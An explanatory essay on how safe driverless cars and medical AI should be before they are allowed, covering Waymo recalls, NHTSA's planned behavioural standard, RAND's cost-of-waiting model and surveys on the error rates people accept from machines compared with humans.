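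Matching the safest available fleet is a poor requirement for permission to drive. If regulators banned every other fleet, more people would travel with human drivers, who crash more often. The safest fleet's record works better as a target for improvement, because it shows what engineers can achieve.

### Failures that a crash rate leaves out

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) called it unacceptable that driverless cars were obstructing emergency crews. It rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and described the failure to handle them as a "functional insufficiency", the kind of weakness that ISO 21448 covers. The agency also noted that human drivers who do this can be fined or even jailed. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interpreted it as aimed at Waymo.

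US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the fault. Waymo issued a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update.

Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones (TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, 2026). *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo also suspended its freeway service (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). An earlier recall followed a problem with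 a flooded road (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026).

The IIHS figures could not have shown most of these failures, because the study measured crashes and excluded freeways. A fleet could repeatedly block ambulances or pass school buses without any change in its crash rate.

A company might reply that the average matters more. Human drivers would have been in about 74 injury crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars were in 14, although part of the difference is because some of them were carrying no one. Suppose each illegal pass of a school bus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. The 19 passes would then injure 0.02 children on average, compared with about 60 fewer injury crashes. On these numbers, taking the whole fleet off the road because of these passes would do more harm than good.

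A good average safety record is a good reason to keep the fleet on the road while engineers work on the fault, but not to leave the fault in place. The company can repair the software, or keep the cars away from bus routes when children are travelling to and from school. Either would prevent the illegal passes and preserve nearly all of the benefit. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to do one or the other.

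Waymo, for example, suspended freeway driving but kept the rest of its service running. This reduced the cars' operating domain, the range of conditions in which they are permitted to work. The case for such a restriction is stronger after a first repair fails, as it did in Austin, because there is then less reason to trust the company's belief that it has fixed the problem.

Shared software makes these faults both worse and easier to correct. A driver who ignores a ramp closure puts one car in a construction zone, but the same fault in a fleet affects thousands of cars. A successful update corrects all of them at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

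Engineers can't fix everything at once, so expected harm is still useful for setting priorities. If a team could spend the next month either on a fault in how its cars handle school buses or on one that injures someone every week, it should probably restrict the cars near buses and work on the second fault.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known case for accepting imperfect driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths under three policies, which would allow the cars on the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Their scenarios varied in how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how safe human driving becomes. The 10% policy saved more lives than the other two in nearly all scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of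 lives over several decades.

A much simpler model shows why. If human drivers would cause D deaths a year, driverless cars cover a share s of all miles, and they are safer by a fraction g, then

lives saved in a year = D × s × g

Suppose D is 40,000 and driverless cars are 10% safer than human drivers in year 1. This advantage grows by 5 percentage points a year until it reaches 90%. From the year they launch, driverless cars take over another 2% of all miles each year. If the government allows them in year 1, they save about 302,000 lives over 30 years. If it waits until year 14, when they are 75% safer, they save about 110,000 over the same 30 years.

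Most of the difference comes from the assumption that a later launch delays the spread of the cars. In the first five years, the early launch saves only about 2,800 lives. If cars launched in year 14 could immediately drive as many miles as the early ones would be driving by then, waiting would lead to about 36,000 additional deaths instead of 192,000. Such a fast rollout is unrealistic because factories and depots take time to build, but it shows how heavily the result depends on the speed of adoption.

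The model also assumes that crashes don't provoke a public backlash. If a series of shocking crashes led to a ban after year 3, and the cars returned only in year 15, the early launch would save about 99,000 lives, fewer than waiting would. A company that leaves known faults in its cars makes a backlash more likely, so anyone who accepts RAND's argument has a reason to want those faults fixed quickly.

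Critics of early launch also object that some of the harm falls on people who, unlike a robotaxi's passengers, did not choose the risk, such as cyclists on the same road. Some of the people a new technology kills would also have lived without it. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city, and driverless cars would kill 90, of whom only 30 would also have died with human drivers. The driverless cars would save 70 people and kill 60 others who would have lived.

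Cyclists did not choose the risk from human drivers either, so this objection can't justify keeping the more dangerous traffic. The objection is much stronger when driverless cars raise the risk to one group. If human drivers would kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 50 pedestrians, total deaths fall by 10% while pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a positive risk balance for each group of road users. Waymo's record in the IIHS study is too short to test whether it meets that requirement, with one crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists.

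Another worry is that a car that seems 10% safer may be more dangerous. In the simple model, driverless cars cover 2% of miles in the first year, so if they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 80 extra deaths. Limiting the size of a fleet reduces this risk. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. If the first 2,500 each drove 50,000 miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would cause about 1.4 deaths. Even if the Zoox vehicles were twice as deadly, they would cause only about 1.4 extra deaths a year.

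RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% safer. That choice is now less pressing for Waymo, whose crash rate in the IIHS study is already 68% below the human average. But RAND modelled deaths, and there is still little evidence on Waymo's death rate. A new company's cars may also start much closer to 10% safer.

### The planned US standard

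The United States does not yet have a national performance standard for driverless cars, but NHTSA plans one based on required behaviours. According to the Office of Management and Budget's entry for the rule, the agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The entry does not mention a maximum crash rate.

NHTSA's work on the rule is at an early stage. The agency scheduled a first notice, which would only ask for comments, for October 2026. In September, Holland & Knight (2026) described the agency as still developing the notice. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a 19 November summary of the agency's plans, does not mention it. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that officials aim to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

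That may be difficult. In July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards group to gather data for the standard (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). If the consortium takes the full three years, it will finish about six months after the term ends. Safety advocates argue that its work must not replace binding rules (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). In June, NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating driverless cars (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

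A list of required behaviours has practical advantages over a crash rate. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, but a new model has no crash record to check. An inspector can place a school bus on a test track and see whether the car stops. Such tests also cover failures that do not cause crashes. A bill in Congress takes the same approach to emergency crews, requiring companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice (Mondaq, 2026).

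But a list covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a manufacturer can tune a car to the published tests. A car might stop for a yellow bus on a dry track and miss one in heavy rain. A crash rate would eventually reflect any fault that causes enough crashes, even one nobody had foreseen, but only after people had been hurt.

NHTSA also plans to identify metrics that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency, which could combine the two approaches. For example, a rule could require a car to stop for the bus in every test and also limit how many buses per 100,000 the fleet may illegally pass on real roads. To enforce that limit, NHTSA would need to know how many buses the cars had encountered. Companies do not currently have to report even how many miles their cars drive, and Teoh and colleagues want the agency to require this.

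## Should machines be held to lower error rates than people?

In surveys, people usually ask for more than a positive risk balance, but how much more varies widely between studies. The largest study of error rates found no consistent difference between the standards people set for machines and for humans.

### What people say they accept

A hospital in Copenhagen had spent almost a year preparing to use AI to diagnose arthritis in knee X-rays, and the AI got the first patient wrong. At a morning meeting afterward, the radiology department asked staff what error rate they would accept on these X-rays from human readers, and then from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

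The researchers left out a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that answer would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The staff's limits were also hard to meet. In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such X-rays, and this AI had an error rate of 13%, so if a department applied the 6.8% limit to both, it might find that neither met it.

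Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. They asked how many of 100 insolvent people a credit-scoring system would wrongly pass and how many such errors would be acceptable, then asked the same about wrongly failing solvent people. They also asked about predicting reoffending, choosing job applicants and judging whether someone lives healthily, with half the respondents answering about algorithms and half about human experts.

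Respondents thought that algorithms got about 20–30% of cases wrong, but would accept an error rate of only 5–7%. They held human experts to much the same standard. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 cases from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms than from humans.

Real systems fall far short of this standard. Rebitschek and colleagues compared accuracy using the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 50% is no better than guessing. COMPAS, the tool used in Broward County, scores 68%, and the German credit score reaches 81% on the equivalent measure for defaults. The researchers estimated, using a simplified method, that a system with a 6% rate of each kind of error would score about 94%.

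In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent measured how much safer people require driverless cars to be than human-driven ones. They showed 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. About half the participants judged human-driven cars and the rest judged driverless ones, so nobody was asked to compare the two. The researchers then calculated the risk that a given share of each group would accept. For deaths, driverless cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 and 2.4.

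The Chinese answers come from the same survey as an earlier paper, Liu, Yang and Xu's *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

In a follow-up, 120 young Koreans judged the risk of a driverless taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. They found it as acceptable as another group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi. The researchers tested only equal safety and five times the safety, so a taxi two or three times as safe might have been just as acceptable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human average, which makes its cars about three times as safe by that measure.

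In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind such answers by interviewing 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was testing AI in breast screening. The women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer, because they saw mistakes as human, while most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Even so, they would not opt out of screening that used AI. The researchers had invited 63 women, and those who agreed had high trust in healthcare, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

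### Have attitudes moved?

In the most recent direct survey, from 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*) mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. One question described a nurse who assesses people with chest pain. She refers 84 of every 100 emergencies, but also 66 of every 100 people who don't need a referral. Physicians wanted an AI to catch at least 95 of every 100 emergencies, and the public wanted it to catch all of them. Both groups wanted it to refer no more than 50 of every 100 people who don't need a referral.

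The questions and respondents differed between these studies, so the results do not show whether the accepted error rate has changed. The closest thing to a repeated question was put to dermatologists. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey in Australia, found that 30.3% said an AI must match the best dermatologist before they would use it, close to the 32% reported earlier.

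General attitudes toward automation in the United States have become somewhat less favourable. Drivers' comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell between 2019 and 2025, although their comfort with automated trains rose, according to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). In a poll commissioned by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% of 1,007 adults were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024.

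In a survey by the car-market firm Cox Automotive, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted driverless cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Of those who had ridden in one, 83% had a higher opinion of the technology afterwards.

### What the surveys cannot show

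People do not always keep to the risk limits they state. The next table shows the yearly risk of dying on the roads that half of Liu and colleagues' participants would accept, alongside the risk they actually faced.

| Yearly risk of death | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for driverless cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Acceptable for human-driven cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
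| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

Real traffic was about eight times as dangerous as the Koreans' limit for human drivers and 90 times as dangerous as the Chinese limit. People may use the roads because they have little choice, so their driving doesn't prove that they are content with the danger. But a regulator who enforced these limits would have to ban human driving. What people say about medical AI is also a poor guide to whether they use it. In the Ohio State poll, 51% of respondents had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional.

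The wording of a question also matters. About 21 of every 1,000 borrowers in Germany default. On average, the respondents would let a credit-scoring system miss one of these and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. Although these limits sound strict, about three quarters of the people flagged would have repaid their loans. Respondents might have answered differently if the interviewer had given them that figure.

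Answers about safety may also reflect other worries. Around 85% of the 4,631 US adults in a University of California study expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, a worry that a lower crash rate would not remove (KPBS, *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*, 2026). Oversight can matter as well as accuracy. In a study of medical AI, people were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI when a clinician was present (HPN, *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, 2026).

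Experience with driverless cars may make people more comfortable with them, but surveys can exaggerate this effect. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of the riders probably took the ride because they were already comfortable with the idea.

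### Reasons for a stricter standard

Two of the Swedish women pointed out that an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Suppose a national screening programme sees 200 cancers a week, and its radiologists miss 5% of them. An AI would miss 4% in a normal week, but in one week out of 100 a faulty update would make it miss them all. Its average miss rate is

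0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 100% = 4.96%

A designer with a good-outcome target who counted only missed cancers would narrowly prefer the AI, but one with a bounded-loss target might reject it, because 200 missed cancers in one week is an extreme loss that separate radiologists would almost never produce.

This is a good reason to limit shared failures, but a lower everyday error rate wouldn't limit them. Even if the AI missed only 2% of cancers in a normal week, it would still miss 200 in the bad week. The programme would do better to try each update in 5% of its clinics first, which would cut that number to about ten, as long as staff noticed the fault within the week.

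Repeated errors also make a second opinion less useful. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers independently, together they miss 1%. Two copies of an AI with the same miss rate still miss 10%, because a fixed program always gives the same answer to the same image. A hospital can avoid this by pairing an AI with a person. Viberg Johansson and colleagues report that in a trial of 55,581 women at the Stockholm hospital, replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI led to more detected cancers and fewer recalls.

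Another argument for a stricter standard is that blame is harder to assign when a machine fails. Some of the Swedish women held the radiologist responsible whatever the AI did, while one thought that even a radiologist's mistake might come from a flaw in the equipment. However, making such errors rarer doesn't help a patient whose cancer the AI missed get compensation. A law that makes the hospital or the manufacturer pay would address the problem directly. Until such a law exists, a stricter standard may be a reasonable substitute, since a company that doesn't pay for its errors has less reason to prevent them.

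People exposed to a machine's errors may also not have consented to them. Behnam Taebi, a philosopher of technology, holds that people have a moral right to be informed about a risk and to consent to it. He also cites Sven Ove Hansson's objection that consent implies a veto, which an engineering project can't give to everyone it affects. A hospital can offer a patient a human reader, but a city can't ask every cyclist to consent to every robotaxi. As with the objection to an early launch of driverless cars, lack of consent is not by itself a reason to prefer a human. It better supports informing people and letting them refuse where practical.

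Some drivers have a more personal reason to demand extra safety. Earlier research summarised in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) found that most people rate their own driving as above average. Many of them could be right. In the earlier example with invented figures, the sober and attentive driver had a third fewer crashes than average. She would be worse off in a car that was only 10% safer than average, but better off in one that was twice as safe. Her case therefore supports requiring automated cars to match a careful driver, not to be four or five times as safe as an average one.

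Another reason to hold a new machine to a lower error rate is its short record. Suppose human readers get 12% of knee X-rays wrong, and a hospital wants 95% confidence that an AI does better. The AI can make at most 6 errors in 100 test cases, or about 102 (just over 10%) in 1,000. The maximum acceptable error rate in the test rises towards the human rate as the hospital tests more cases.

### The harm a stricter standard can do

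Requiring a machine to perform far better than people can leave decisions with a person who makes more errors than the machine. Suppose an AI for chest pain catches 92 of every 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 55 of every 100 other patients. It beats the nurse on both counts but fails the standards of both groups in the Swedish survey. If a clinic rejects the AI for that reason and keeps the nurse, the clinic will miss eight more of every 100 emergencies and needlessly refer 11 more of every 100 other patients.

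The public's wish for no missed emergencies is especially hard to satisfy. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson notes that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease by making it label everyone as sick, but such an AI is useless. The respondents ruled out this solution by also limiting needless referrals. No test could show that an AI meets both requirements, because a test with no missed emergencies cannot rule out a small miss rate.

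RAND's estimate of the lives lost by waiting for safer cars is the best-known argument of this kind for driverless cars. Liu and colleagues accept that requiring the cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers could cost many lives and would keep the cars from getting the experience they need to become that safe. But they also fear that a lenient rule would cause a public backlash. They suggest risk bands like those of Britain's HSE, in which a car no safer than a human driver is unacceptable and one dozens or hundreds of times safer than current traffic is broadly acceptable. They do not intend regulators to apply this model immediately.

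It can even be right to accept a machine that makes more errors than people. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly lower accuracy would be worth it if AI relieved overworked radiologists. Suppose an AI misreads 13% of 10,000 knee X-rays a year and radiologists would misread 12%. The AI makes 100 more errors, but if each X-ray takes a radiologist three minutes, it also frees 500 hours. Radiologists could do more good by spending those hours on scans that might show cancer than by reading the knee X-rays slightly more accurately. This argument would not justify using a less accurate AI for the cancer scans, and it fails if the hospital responds by employing fewer radiologists.

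### Acceptance and acceptability

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) draws a distinction that bears on how much weight a regulator should give to what people say they want. Social acceptance means that a community accepts or tolerates a technology, while ethical acceptability is a judgement people reach by thinking through the moral issues it raises. The conditions that van Lier and colleagues place on residual risk depend on the same distinction.

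A community can accept a risk that it should not have to accept. In one of Taebi's examples, a company asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that the plant would enrich uranium or giving them any estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities further away instead of those next to the proposed sites. Taebi also warns that compensation can become a bribe.

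Opinions about error rates have similar problems. In the German survey, 61% of respondents overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS, so many people who would tolerate such a tool may be picturing a more accurate one. Answers also depend on who is asked. People who had recently been unemployed were more willing to let an algorithm approve unsuitable job applicants, an error that might help them.

People also sometimes reject something that would leave them better off, like the AI for chest pain. But Taebi argues that experts should not decide alone. The people exposed to a risk know things about their own situation that experts do not, and their fears can draw attention to real moral problems.

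Public opinion is therefore more useful for some parts of a threshold than for others. The Swedish women preferred extra recalls to missed cancers, and they know better than an engineer how distressing a recall is. Their views should help determine how many false alarms to accept for each cancer detected. But a survey can't establish how often an AI misses cancers, or whether a stricter limit would save lives.

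Taebi proposes combining opinion and ethical analysis through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with moral principles and broader theories, and revise each until they fit together. A panel of patients might begin with the view that an AI must never miss an emergency. If they learned that this rule would exclude an AI that misses eight in 100 emergencies and keep a nurse who misses 16, they might decide that the AI only has to do better than the nurse, provided that no group of patients is worse off. Or they might keep a stricter limit because they doubt the AI's test results, in which case the clinic would know to collect more evidence.
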